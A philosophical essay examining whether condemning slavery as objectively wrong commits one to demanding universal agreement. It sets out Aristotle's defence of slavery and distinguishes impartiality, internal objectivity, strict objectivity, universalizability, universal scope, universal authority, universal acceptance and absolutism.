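# Objectivity and Universality in Moral Judgement: Can One Hold That Slavery Is Wrong Without Demanding That Everyone Agree?

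## The question and the terms it needs

Objectivity and universality are two properties that people often claim for their moral judgements. A judgement is objective if it is true or false independently of what anyone thinks or feels. It is universal if it holds for everyone, which may mean that it covers everyone's conduct, that it gives everyone a reason to comply, or that everyone must accept it. Philosophers study both properties in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean, what (if anything) makes them true, and how anyone could know them. Whether slavery is wrong is a question for ethics in the ordinary sense, while metaethics covers what a person is doing in calling it wrong.

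Suppose a woman says that slavery is wrong, then learns that the Greeks and Romans kept slaves as a matter of course and that some of their most careful thinkers defended the practice. She seems to have two options. She can insist that slavery is simply wrong, but then she appears to be saying that everyone must agree with her, including the Greeks. That sounds arrogant, since she probably holds her opinion because of when and where she was born. Or she can say that it is only her view, or her society's, but then her objection starts to look like a matter of taste, such as disliking coriander, and that is not how she meant it. Most people think the wrongness of slavery is more than a matter of taste or local custom, and *Moral Realism* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats making sense of that thought as part of what is at stake in metaethics. The question is whether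 she can instead hold that slavery is wrong, including the slavery the Greeks practised, without demanding that everyone agree.

### Ancient slavery and Aristotle's defence of it

The puzzle is a serious one because the people who accepted slavery had thought about it and knew more than a mild form of it. The philosopher Catherine Wilson describes the practice in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* Slaves did most of the work in fields, mines, building and workshops. Owners got them by raiding, war, purchase and inheritance, by agreements with the destitute, and by collecting abandoned children. Greek and Roman law allowed an owner to beat slaves, kill them, work them to death or use them for sex. Some slaves were tutors, musicians or scribes, and Wilson grants that their lives may not have been terrible. In Athens, slaves considerably outnumbered male citizens, and most were foreigners.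 Children inherited the condition and masters rarely freed anyone, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Defense of Slavery* (2019). Scheidel (2013), in *Slavery*, describes Rome as the largest slave society in history, with slaves in the millions.

Aristotle gave a philosophical defence of slavery in his *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC. He starts from the household, which needs both lifeless and living instruments, and calls a slave "a living possession". If shuttles could weave by themselves, he remarks, masters would not need slaves. He then asks whether anyone is by nature meant to be a slave, or whether all slavery is contrary to nature. He thinks that in anything made up of parts, one part rules and another obeys. The soul rules the body, the intellect rules the appetites, human beings rule tame animals and men rule women, and he holds that this benefits the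 ruled as well as the ruler. He concludes that if there are people who stand to others as body stands to soul, whose best work is bodily and who can follow reasoning without having it themselves, they are better off under a master, and slavery is "both expedient and right" for them.

Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries disagreed with him, holding that the difference between slave and free exists only by law and is therefore unjust. He partly agrees. By custom, the victors in a war owned whatever they took, including people. Aristotle observes that the war may have been unjust, and that under this rule men of the highest rank would become slaves if they were captured and sold. He admits that nature often fails to give slaves and free men the different bodies it intends for them. He also says that master and slave have no common interest where slavery rests on law and force alone.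 His own theory therefore implies that some of the slaves in Athens should not have been slaves.

Aristotle claimed that natural slaves lack reason, but Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, argues that he cannot have meant this without restriction. Anyone who had met a foreign craftsman could have refuted the unrestricted claim. Aristotle counted non-Greeks as natural slaves, yet he credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics, and he must have known that Xerxes' Persians had managed the logistics of invading Greece. On Heath's reading, Aristotle denied them only the capacity to deliberate about how to live well overall, weighing many moral considerations together. This makes the theory more coherent but no more humane. It implies that most of the human race may justly be slaves, including, as Heath points out, Northern Europeans like himself.

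Heath does not believe that any human beings fit Aristotle's description, or that it would be just to enslave them if they did. Better acquaintance with Persians might have settled the first disagreement, which is about human psychology, but not the second, which is moral. If the whole disagreement were factual, the woman's puzzle would be much smaller, because she and Aristotle would share their moral principles and he would simply be mistaken about foreigners. Some philosophers think that most moral disagreement is of this kind. It is hard to be sure how much disagreement would remain if Aristotle had his facts right, but his readiness to treat a person as part of someone else's household equipment suggests that some would.

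### Five views of what the judgement amounts to

Philosophers who agree completely about slavery can disagree about what they are doing when they condemn it.

Realists hold that the sentence "slavery is wrong" purports to report a fact, as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that it is true because the fact is as reported. Traditionally, calling a view realist also implies that the fact is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates objectivity with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think but is worth a thousand dollars only because people value it at that. For the traditional realist, slavery is wrong whatever people think, just as the diamond is made of carbon whatever people think. Dancy (2011) says in *Moral realism* that agreement can no more make an act right than it can make a bomb safe.

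Error theorists accept that "slavery is wrong" is a factual claim, but deny that there is any such fact. They treat moral talk roughly as an atheist treats talk of God. An error theorist may loathe slavery as much as anyone, but will not say that "slavery is wrong" is true.

Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes and do not fundamentally describe facts. In A. J. Ayer's blunt early version, from 1936, saying "stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of special disapproval. "Slavery is wrong" would then be "Slavery!!" in the same tone. Later expressivists have tried to show that they are still entitled to call such judgements true.

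Relativists hold that a moral judgement can be true, but only relative to a moral framework, and that there is more than one framework. "Slavery is wrong" might be true relative to the standards of a modern democracy and false relative to those of ancient Athens. On this view, there is no further question about which verdict is true independently of any framework.

Constructivists think that moral truths follow from commitments people already have, when worked out from a suitable standpoint, such as that of a fully rational agent or an impartial spectator. On this view, slavery is wrong because nobody judging from that standpoint would accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a kind of realism or a rival to it.

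Any of these five theorists could sign a petition against slavery. Their quarrel is over what the signature means.

### Reasons, motives and blame

The word "reason" has two uses that are easy to mix up. It can mean a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, or a motive, which is whatever moves the person to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a finance minister considering a tax on sugary drinks. The tax would reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. This is her motive, but it isn't a normative reason for someone in her office to introduce the tax.

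A slaveholder might free his slaves because feeding them has become expensive, without ever considering the harm he was doing them. Another might see that harm clearly and not be moved by it. Neither his indifference nor the wrongness of slavery settles whether he had a reason to stop. Some philosophers tie a person's reasons to that person's desires, so a slaveholder with no relevant desire is a serious difficulty for them. The claim that morality "applies to everyone" can therefore mean either that slaveholding is wrong whoever does it or that every slaveholder has a reason to give it up.

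Judging an act is also different from blaming the person who did it. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines an ordinary Sumerian lord who buys and sells debtors and prisoners of war, makes them work without pay, and separates families when it suits him. Nobody in the lord's world has ever thought to object to slavery on principle. Rosen has no doubt that the lord acts wrongly, but thinks he would have needed to be a moral genius to see it, and concludes that anger at him is out of place. Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses people in this way, as Sliwa (2020) sets out in *Excuse without Exculpation*. Aristotle is harder to excuse than the Sumerian, since he knew the objection and wrote it down. Whichever side is right about ignorance, judging an act is still different from blaming the person. Part of the woman's discomfort may come from a feeling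 that condemning slavery also means condemning everyone who lived by it.

### Two reactions to past slavery

Wilson's essay describes two positions that a person in this discomfort is likely to adopt, and gives them unflattering names. "Dogmatic Realism", which she attributes to Russ Shafer-Landau, holds that slavery was always wrong, that a few ancient opponents knew this while most people did not, and that we know it now. "Anthropological Antirealism", which she attributes to Jesse Prinz, treats moral beliefs, including ours, as data about a tribe. On this view, our tribe prefers that there be no slaves, and saying that the ancients should have shared this preference is like regretting that Victorian ladies wore whalebone corsets.

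She brings five objections to the realist and admits that each is contestable. Two concern knowledge. The ancients were reflective people with the same basic emotions as ours, so it is unclear why we should trust our justifications over theirs, and moral opinion has changed before in ways nobody foresaw, so it may change again. These objections ought to lower anyone's confidence, but they leave open whether slavery was wrong, unless nothing can be true that nobody knows, which is her third objection. The fourth is the question of when it became true that slavery is wrong, whether at the big bang or when the first person became a slave. The fifth is that "slavery was always wrong" has no possible use, and so no meaning, whereas a statement about forced labour in today's diamond mines can rouse people to act. This seems the weakest of the five, because people arguing about reparations or statues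 of slave traders use sentences about past wrongs all the time.

Wilson thinks antirealists have trouble accounting for moral learning. If moral beliefs are only a tribe's preferences, then opinion about slavery has changed without anyone discovering anything. Her antirealist is something of a composite. He denies that moral claims are true or false at all, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) presents Prinz as holding that they are true relative to the sentiments of whoever makes them. Her objection has some force against either view.

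Wilson's answer depends on who counts as "we". "We" can claim to have put someone on the moon, although the people of Redbridge, a London borough, did no such thing, and it is known that water is H2O even though many people have never learned it. In the same way, she argues, a collective that includes both the ancients and us has learned through centuries of discussion, observation, protest and experiment that slavery is wrong, and this is known even though many people alive today do not believe it. How widely to define "we" is a practical choice, and she thinks there are sometimes good reasons to define it narrowly. But she argues that ancient slavery must have been wrong, because otherwise we would have learned nothing about it since, which "seems plainly false". A determined antirealist will reply that we have changed without learning anything. Wilson anticipates this reply, and her answer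 ultimately appeals to how implausible it sounds.

### One name for two ideas

Both of the positions Wilson starts from treat objectivity and universality as inseparable. The realist accepts both, and the antirealist rejects both. Common usage encourages this, because "moral objectivism" can mean either realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of opinion, or universalism, the view that one set of moral standards holds for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on relativism defines moral objectivism partly as the view that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false "in an absolute or universal sense", which leaves open whether their truth depends on what people think or feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* combines both ideas when it describes the objectivist as looking for a single set of principles that is "objectively valid and universally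 binding".

The Stanford entry on anti-realism objects to setting realism against relativism. It argues that relativism denies absolutism, the view that moral truth need not be relativised to any person or group, and that whether moral facts are objective is a separate question. It suggests that people who oppose realism to relativism have usually confused the two distinctions, and that many psychological studies of belief in objectivity do the same. A woman who tells her friends that slavery is objectively wrong may therefore mean only that its wrongness does not depend on anyone's opinion, while they take her to mean that everyone must agree with her.

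## What "objective" and "universal" can each mean

The woman and her friends have misunderstood each other over the word "objective". Magni (2017), in *Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, finds three uses of it in metaethics alone. Some philosophers call moral judgements objective if they can be true or false at all, others if a rational method can settle them, and others if they answer to a moral reality that exists independently of us. The first use is too weak for what the woman has in mind, since even "I dislike coriander" can be true or false. She wants to know how far the truth about slavery is independent of what people think and feel about it. Five ideas about this are worth separating, and they run roughly from weakest to strongest.

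### Senses of "objective"

In everyday speech, an objective person is impartial. She sets aside what she stands to gain and would give the same verdict whoever the parties were. The philosopher Thomas Nagel calls the extreme of this process the "view from nowhere". The woman's judgement about slavery is objective in this sense if her own position plays no part in it, and the test is whether she would still think slavery wrong if she owned the plantation. Impartiality is a merit in a judge, but it doesn't settle what makes the verdict true. A fair-minded person may be wrong because she has bad information, and a slave who curses his master purely out of self-interest can still be right.

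Noreikaitė (2024), in *Moral Certainty instead of Moral Objectivity*, thinks detachment is so central to objectivity that we should stop looking for objectivity in morality. She is arguing against Ronald Dworkin, who held that there are objective truths about value but that only moral argument, conducted from inside morality, can establish them. She objects that moral judgement needs what objectivity requires us to leave behind. What a person owes a particular friend depends on their history together, which no general norm of friendship contains, and a principle cannot guide anyone who has not first made it her own. Both points seem right, but they are about how people reach moral judgements and live by them, while Dworkin was talking about what makes such judgements true. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, was not a detached observer of it, but it does not follow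 that slavery was wrong only from his point of view.

Internal objectivity is a more demanding idea. A judgement has it if the judgement can be mistaken by standards contained in a person's or community's own values, whatever they believe those standards imply. The philosopher Sharon Street has built a theory of reasons on this idea. By her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. She can therefore be wrong about what follows from her own values, given the facts.

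Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, illustrates this with the example of Laura, who is about to order bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. She thinks people shouldn't eat endangered species and cares about being properly informed, so she is already making a mistake, although she will recognise it only when somebody tells her. She might instead know that bluefin tuna is endangered but fail to connect this with her view about eating endangered species. Or she might never have questioned ordering tuna, because her parents always ordered it, although she would like to be someone who questions such things. In all three cases, her mistake doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion about eating tuna.

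Slaveholders could make the same kind of mistake. Aristotle's theory implied that some of the slaves in Athens should have been free, so an Athenian who accepted the theory but saw nothing wrong with his neighbour's slaveholding may have been mistaken by his own standards. The test for internal objectivity is whether a slaveholder could approve of slavery and yet be wrong about what his own values, together with the facts, imply.

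Internal objectivity relies on an internal standard of truth, which tests a judgement against the values of the person who makes it. An external standard tests it against something other than anyone's values. The internal standard is much less mysterious, since people's values certainly exist and we can find out whether they fit together. Its weakness is that a person's values can fit together perfectly and still be horrible. Hopster discusses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, who is coherent and well informed and wants to torture people for fun. By the internal standard, Caligula is right that he has a reason to do it, and a coherent slaveholder would be in the same position. Both could be wrong by an external standard, but anyone who appeals to one must explain what it is and how we know about it.

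Some truths depend on a group's conventions but not on any one person's opinion. *The Many Moral Realisms* (Sayre-McCord, 1986) gives the examples of legality and moves in a game. A chess player cannot make bishops move like rooks by believing that they do. In the same way, if a society's moral code made "slavery is wrong" true, its truth would not depend on any individual's opinion. The test is whether slavery would still be wrong if a particular slaveholder in that society, or the woman herself, sincerely thought otherwise.

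Claims that depend on people can still be true. Sayre-McCord points out that reports of pain depend on somebody's mind and are often literally true, and that there are facts about what the law forbids even though people made the law. So someone who thinks the wrongness of slavery depends on people has not denied that slavery is wrong. The difficulty for the woman is that the prevailing moral code of Athens allowed slavery.

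She needs at least a truth that does not depend, as the price of a diamond does, on what a whole community thinks. The wrongness of slavery might meet this requirement and still depend on attitudes of a special kind. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that whether an act is right or wrong depends on how an ideal observer, who knows everything and has no stake or passion in the matter, would respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes a view that gives a similar role to what agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. If the Athenians fell short of those conditions, they could all approve of slavery and be wrong.

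A Roman landowner could ask why he should care what an imaginary observer would disapprove of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism gives the example of a stolen newspaper. An ideal observer might condemn the theft, drunken Vikings would cheer it, and medieval samurai would think it dishonourable. These are all facts about how hypothetical people would respond, and calling one of them "wrongness" does not give anyone a reason to care about it.

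Firth and Sayre-McCord understand Firth's theory the same way and disagree only about whether to call it objective. Firth called it objective because on his view the observer does not have to exist. Sayre-McCord classifies it as subjectivist because the truth still depends on somebody's attitudes.

In the strict sense, a moral claim is objective only if its truth does not depend on any attitude towards the matter, actual or idealised. Asking whether slavery would be wrong if an ideal observer approved of it doesn't quite test for this, because a realist may be sure that no ideal observer would. It is better to ask which explains which. Would the observer disapprove of slavery because it is wrong, or is it wrong because she would disapprove? Only a person who thinks that the wrongness comes first takes it to be strictly objective. The Stanford entry has three formulas connecting goodness with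 one person's approval, and they carry over to slavery and disapproval:

- Slavery is wrong if and only if people disapprove of it. General approval would then make it right.
- Slavery is wrong if and only if people would disapprove of it under certain ideal conditions. General approval would not make it right, but the truth still rests on how somebody would respond.
- Slavery is wrong if and only if it merits disapproval. This is compatible with strict objectivity, because slavery might merit disapproval that nobody ever felt or would feel.

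Strict objectivity allows moral facts to depend partly on people's mental states. Much of what is wrong with slavery is the suffering it causes, and a utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness and misery they produce, may think that this is all that is wrong with it. This misery does not depend on the slaves' judging slavery to be wrong, since a slave brought up to think his condition proper could be just as miserable. Elizabeth Tropman's definition, which the Stanford entry reports, allows for this. She counts a moral fact as objective if it does not depend only on someone's belief or attitude about that moral fact, or only on someone's feelings towards the thing in question. The slaves' hatred of slavery can therefore contribute to its wrongness, as long as other things, such as the beatings and the separations, also contribute.

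### Values in the fabric of the world

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, J. L. Mackie (1977) asked for more than objectivity in the strict sense, since he wanted to know whether values belong to the "fabric of the world". R. M. Hare had said that he did not understand the question. He imagined two worlds in which people care about exactly the same things, one with objective values built into it and one without, and could see no difference between them. Mackie replied that only in the world with objective values does something back up people's concerns.

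He added that Hare had considered only people whose concerns are already formed. If the wrongness of slavery were part of the fabric of the world, a Roman landowner could come to oppose slavery simply by finding something out. In a world without objective values, he could come to oppose it only by developing a new sentiment. This seems a fair answer to Hare, though the landowner might be unable to tell which had happened to him.

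Mackie took his picture of objective values from Plato. In the *Republic*, people who come to know the Form of the Good learn from it what to do and cannot help wanting to do it, which is why Plato would trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. A value of this kind is independent of everyone's attitudes. It also gives people direction whatever they want, and knowing it is enough to move them. Sayre-McCord doubts that realists need anything like Plato's Forms. One can think that slavery is wrong independently of all attitudes, and also that a landowner could see this clearly and still keep his slaves. Mackie concluded that there are no objective values, partly because moral codes vary so much with ways of life. Someone who agrees with him that no value has all three features may still think that some values have one or two of them.

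### Senses of "universal"

A universal claim is about every member of some group, so its meaning depends on which group. Universal suffrage, for example, gives a vote to every adult citizen of one country and to nobody else. A universal moral claim may be about all similar cases, all agents or all believers, and it may concern what agents do or what they have reason to do.

Universalizability concerns similar cases. It is a requirement of consistency on the person judging. With *a* ≈ *b* for "acts *a* and *b* are alike in every relevant respect", it runs:

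∀*j* ∀*a* ∀*b* (if *j* judges *a* wrong and *a* ≈ *b*, then *j* must judge *b* wrong)

Whoever judges one case wrong must judge every relevantly similar case wrong. Someone who condemns slavery in Athens must also condemn it in Virginia, point to a relevant difference, or withdraw her judgement about Athens. This constraint is limited because people disagree about which differences are relevant. Aristotle could satisfy it by applying his theory of natural slavery to everyone it fits, including Heath's Northern Europeans. The requirement is that each person's own judgements be consistent, so she can meet it without agreeing with anyone else.

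Universal scope concerns agents and what they do:

∀*x* (if *x* holds slaves, then *x* acts wrongly)

Here *x* stands for any agent, whatever their culture or beliefs, so the claim covers Aristotle's neighbours as well as a trafficker today. The order of the quantifiers matters when people talk about whole moral codes. "There is one code that applies to everyone" (∃*c* ∀*x*) is a universalist claim. A relativist can accept that "for everyone there is some code that applies to them" (∀*x* ∃*c*), just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. The people whose conduct a rule covers can also differ from the people it protects, as with "Nobody may enslave a Greek", which covers everyone but protects only Greeks.

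Universal authority concerns agents' reasons:

∀*x* ∀*d* (if *x* has desires *d*, then *x* has a reason not to hold slaves)

The claim is that every agent has a reason not to hold slaves, whatever that agent wants. This is stronger than a claim of universal scope, and philosophers who think reasons depend on desires will resist it.

The phrase "universally valid" can hide differences of this sort. Magni borrows a distinction from the philosophy of law, where a rule may be valid in the sense that it was created by the proper procedure and has not been repealed, or in the sense that people are bound to obey it. Roman slave law could be valid in the first sense even if nobody was morally bound by it. Similarly, a person who calls the condemnation of slavery universally valid may mean that it is well founded whoever makes it, or that it binds everyone.

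Universal acceptance is about what people believe. It can mean that everyone does think slavery is wrong, which was certainly false in Aristotle's day. It can also mean that everyone would think so under specified good conditions, such as full information and clear thinking.

Hopster's own proposal belongs with the conditional form, although he calls it an account of objectivity. He suggests that a moral judgement is more objective the more diverse the standpoints from which it follows, and fully objective if it follows from every moral agent's standpoint. Slavery would then be fully objectively wrong if the landowner, the abolitionist and everyone else would conclude that it is wrong after thinking through their own values. This would be a fact about what all moral agents would accept, and it would leave open whether slavery is wrong because they would accept it.

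Demanding agreement is something a speaker does. In *Universality in Morality*, Skomorokhov (2020) recounts how an officer named Aleksey Orlov ended a speech in a nineteenth-century Petersburg salon by exclaiming, "No honest man can have a different opinion on that score!" Mikhail Lunin, later one of the Decembrist revolutionaries, answered that perhaps some honest man did. They fought a duel, and Lunin nearly died.

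Skomorokhov blames universalizability, which he thinks gave Orlov the right to speak as he did. The blame seems misplaced, because Orlov could have applied his opinion to every similar case and still allowed that an honest man might be mistaken about it. His charge that anyone who disagreed must be dishonest started the duel. Some demands for agreement are milder. Gibbard, whom Hopster quotes, thinks that anyone who claims objectivity for a moral judgement exerts "conversational pressure" on the listener to accept it. If so, the woman demands something of her friends just by speaking as she does, though much less than Orlov did. A demand for agreement also differs from a demand for compliance, since a law against slavery requires the slaveholder to let people go, whatever he thinks.

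### Universal rules and rules without exceptions

"Absolute" is also ambiguous. It can mean "not relative", as when Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, says that torturing a pig for pleasure is simply wrong, not "wrong-for-me but maybe okay-for-you". It can also mean "without exceptions", and absolutism in this sense is quite different from universalism.

A universal rule can include exceptions. As Skomorokhov describes it, Hare replaces "do not lie" with a longer rule that anyone with certain properties must not lie in situations of a certain kind. This rule is still universal because it mentions no particular person or place. Similarly, adding "except in self-defence" to "never kill a human being" makes the rule no longer absolute, but it remains universal. Skomorokhov objects that this approach reduces moral choice to looking things up in a table of logarithms, an image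 he takes from Dostoevsky, and that no description of an act in general terms can capture a free decision. He may be right that nobody could live by such a table, but its rules would still be universal.

A moral rule can apply to everyone and still have an exception. Some people bought slaves in order to free them, and were legally slaveholders for a while. Someone who approves of what they did can say that nobody, anywhere, may hold a slave except as a step towards freeing that person. A rule can also have no exceptions but apply to few people, as when a monastery forbids its own monks ever to eat meat.

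### A rule about shoes

Suppose a temple requires visitors to take off their shoes. An attendant who lets his friends in wearing boots is not impartial. A worshipper who thinks the rule lapses on feast days can be mistaken by the standards of the temple's own tradition, so judgements about the rule have internal objectivity. A tourist who keeps his shoes on because he finds the rule silly is still breaking it, so the rule does not depend on any individual's opinion. But it does depend on the community's opinion, because if the worshippers all came to think of shoes as harmless, keeping them on would not be disrespectful. "You ought to take off your shoes here" can therefore be correct, and a visitor can be wrong about it, even though it is not objective in the strict sense.

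The rule is also local. It covers everyone who comes in, foreigners included, but only here, and in a church across the road people may keep their shoes on and take off their hats. Universalizability does not oblige anyone to extend the rule to the church. It does oblige them to extend it to any other temple where shoes mean the same thing, because the rule follows from a principle that mentions no temple at all:

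1. Everyone ought to avoid showing disrespect in places that other people hold sacred.
2. In this temple, wearing shoes shows disrespect.
3. So everyone in this temple ought to take off their shoes.

The principle of respect has universal scope, and it may be strictly objective, even though the premise about shoes is true only because of what the worshippers think of them. The principle can allow for a visitor with an injured foot and still be universal. Whether it has universal authority depends on whether a tourist who doesn't care about other people's feelings has any reason to comply. The rule about shoes does not have universal acceptance, because most of the world has never heard of the temple, though perhaps everyone who knew the facts would come to accept it. The attendant wants people to take off their shoes but does not demand that they agree with the rule.

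This argument could excuse slavery only with a local premise that did much more than report Athenian custom. Someone who thinks the morality of slavery is local might say that everyone ought to respect other people, but that what counts as respect varies from place to place, and in Athens it was compatible with owning a man. The local premise is plausible for shoes because footwear has hardly any moral meaning apart from what people give it. But being worked to death in a mine, or sold away from one's children, was bad for people in Athens for much the same reasons as it is anywhere else.

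### The senses side by side

| Sense | Test question about slavery | The rule about shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Would the judge still call it wrong if she owned the slaves? | Yes, if the attendant treats everyone alike |
| Internal objectivity | Can the slaveholder be wrong about what his own values imply? | Yes |
| Independent of any individual's opinion | Would it be wrong if this one person approved? | Yes |
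| Independent of a community's opinion | Would it be wrong if everyone approved? | No |
| Objective (strict sense) | Is it wrong for some reason other than that anyone, however ideal, does or would disapprove? | No, though the principle of respect may be |
| Universalizability | Must whoever condemns it here condemn every relevantly similar case? | Yes |
| Universal scope | Does every slaveholder act wrongly, whatever their culture? | No, though the principle of respect has it |
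| Universal authority | Does every slaveholder have a reason to stop, whatever they want? | Disputed |
| Universal acceptance | Does everyone think it wrong, or would they under good conditions? | Not in fact; perhaps among people who know the facts |
| Demand for agreement | Is the speaker requiring others to share her judgement? | No, only to comply |
| Absolutism (no exceptions) | Is it wrong in every single case? | No |

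## Whether objectivity and universality imply each other

The woman who condemns ancient slavery may feel that logic alone pushes her into demanding agreement. The argument runs:

1. Slavery is wrong.
2. So whoever denies that slavery is wrong believes something false.
3. Whoever believes something false ought to change their mind.
4. So I must demand that they do.

The argument goes wrong after step 2, so someone who finds its conclusion arrogant does not need to reject the premise and say that slavery is wrong only in her opinion. She may do so anyway because each step looks small.

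### From a false belief to a demand

If slavery is wrong, anyone who thinks it isn't is mistaken, just as anyone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken. A relativist will reject step 2, arguing that the woman's judgement and Aristotle's may each be true relative to a different framework. Anyone else who thinks moral judgements can be true has to accept step 2.

Step 2 requires less objectivity than people tend to suppose. Even if slavery is wrong only because an ideal observer would disapprove of it, Aristotle was mistaken. The step doesn't require certainty either. The woman can think Aristotle was mistaken while allowing some chance that the mistake is hers, as anyone with an opinion on a disputed question does. But she can't think that slavery is wrong and also that he was right to deny it.

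Step 3 is ambiguous. "They ought to change their mind" can mean that their belief is incorrect, or that they have a reason to give it up which they could recognise. Consider a European in 1600 who had seen thousands of swans, all of them white, and believed that all swans were white. His belief was incorrect, because there were black swans in Australia. But he had no evidence that gave him a reason to doubt it, and he would have reasoned worse by dropping it on a whim, even though the belief was false.

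Rosen's Sumerian lord may have been in the same position about slavery. His belief that he was entitled to buy and sell people was false, but if nobody in his world had ever objected to slavery on principle, it is unclear what would have led him to see this. Aristotle had heard the objection, so it is more plausible that he had access to a reason to reject slavery.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare made a point in 1951 that bears on this ambiguity. As Burgess-Jackson summarises it in *An Annotated Bibliography*, "ought" implies "can" whenever people use the word to give advice or guidance, because nobody can give others a rule to do the impossible. If step 3 is advice to the Sumerian lord, it is out of place unless he could have followed it. If it only marks his belief as incorrect, it applies to him regardless of what he could have seen, but then it adds nothing to step 2 and does not support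 a demand.

Even if someone has a reason he could recognise, it doesn't follow that anyone must demand that he act on it. If a dinner guest insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, his host may let the matter drop, even though the guest could check an atlas at home. Slavery matters far more than capitals, but appealing to that difference adds a moral consideration that was not among the premises. To reach step 4, the argument needs a premise such as "anyone who notices that another person is wrong about a serious moral question, and that this person could see the mistake, is obliged to demand that they change their mind". That is a claim about how to treat people who disagree, and someone who hates slavery as much as anybody could reject it. Whether it is justified depends on things like the harm a belief does and who is making the demand. The woman can think Aristotle mistaken, but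 she can't demand that he change his mind, because he has been dead for more than two thousand years.

Someone who says that slavery is wrong is committed to thinking that those who deny it are mistaken, and to judging relevantly similar cases alike. If she means the claim to cover all slaveholding, she must also think that every slaveholder acted wrongly. She need not think that they could all have known this, that they were stupid or wicked not to know it, or that everyone would agree after enough reflection, and she is not committed to making anyone agree with her.

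### Objective truths that are local

That argument concerned one kind of universality, the demand for agreement. Objectivity might still imply that a moral claim applies to everyone. In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, a study of what ordinary people think about harmful acts, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) say that neither objectivity nor universality logically implies the other. Their first example is the belief that an iPhone will fall to the ground if somebody drops it. They call this objectively correct on Earth but not universally correct, since it doesn't apply to the Moon. A phone dropped on the Moon does fall, only more slowly, so a better example is a phone released inside an orbiting space station, where it floats. What happens to the phone varies from place to place but doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

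Their moral example is a dietary rule. Some Jews may believe that eating pork is objectively wrong for Jews but not for Christians. Someone who believes this thinks there is a fact about what each group may eat, and that eating pork would not become acceptable for Jews even if everyone approved of it.

One reply is that these truths become universal once their conditions are stated. The physical claim becomes "a phone let go at rest just above the surface of a planet falls to the ground", which is as true in the space station as in Paris. The dietary claim becomes "anyone whose people has promised God not to eat pork ought not to eat it", which a Christian can accept while still eating pork.

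The reply is supported by Hare's view that a rule is universal as long as it names no individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he distinguished universality from generality, which depends on how wide a class of people or acts the rule covers. "Always give true evidence" is less general than "always tell the truth", but equally universal. The dietary rule, with its condition written in, is universal and very specific. The entry calls Hare's clarity about this distinction his "most important non-disputable contribution to philosophy".

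The reply is correct, but it makes universality cheap. Suppose somebody thinks that slavery was permissible in early wars because victors who could not feed or guard their prisoners would otherwise have killed them. He thinks this is so whatever anyone feels about it, and that slavery in Virginia, where there was no such excuse, was objectively wrong. With *C* for "conditions in which the alternative to slavery is not death", his view is:

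∀*x* (if *x* is in *C* and *x* holds slaves, then *x* acts wrongly)

The woman's view drops the condition:

∀*x* (if *x* holds slaves, then *x* acts wrongly)

Both formulas begin with "for all *x*", and neither mentions an individual. But his view condemns only some slaveholders, and hers follows from it only if every slaveholder is in *C*. Calling the wrongness objective doesn't show that every slaveholder is. She has to argue either that sparing a captive's life does not entitle anyone to own him, or that the Athenians had other choices, as they certainly did about the children their slaves bore. Writing in the conditions therefore makes any objective truth universalizable, but it does not let her condemn every slaveholder.

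Moral Apologetics' *Moral Objectivity & Universality*, an article on a Christian website, argues for a much tighter connection. A moral claim may be universal because everyone believes it, or because it is "applicable to or authoritative for everyone". The article argues that universal belief neither follows from objectivity nor establishes it. Many people may have missed an objective truth, and everyone may share a delusion, although widespread agreement is sometimes evidence of truth, as it is in science. Applicability is another matter. With MO for moral objectivity and Ua for universal applicability or authority, the article concludes that each implies the other:

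MO ↔ Ua

This result depends heavily on the definitions. The article defines moral objectivity as the idea that some moral truths apply to everyone, whatever their preferences, wishes and beliefs, so the definition already includes applying to everyone. If objectivity means only independence from what anyone thinks or feels, we need an argument that it implies universality and another that universality implies it. The dietary rule is a counterexample to the inference from MO to Ua unless we write its condition into the rule. Ua also combines universal scope with universal authority, and one may hold without the other.

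Ua does not imply MO either. If slavery is wrong solely because God disapproves of it, then every slaveholder acts wrongly and perhaps has a reason to stop, but the wrongness depends on somebody's attitude. The example works equally well with an ideal observer in place of God.

Objectivity and universality are closely connected if "objective" only means impartial. Leslie Allan uses the word in roughly this way, as the opposite of parochial and biased, and argues that this makes sense of a long universalist tradition in ethics. Someone who has stopped favouring her own position and her own people will tend to judge similar cases alike, which may be part of why the two ideas seem inseparable.

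### Universal claims that rest on taste

To illustrate how a judgement can be universal without being objective, Sousa and colleagues describe a listener who thinks it wrong for any radio station to play Britney Spears. His judgement covers every station in the world, but he admits that it comes entirely from his distaste for the music, and he doesn't think this distaste has any objective basis. They suggest that a moral subjectivist can likewise call a harmful act wrong for anyone to do while regarding this as only a personal opinion.

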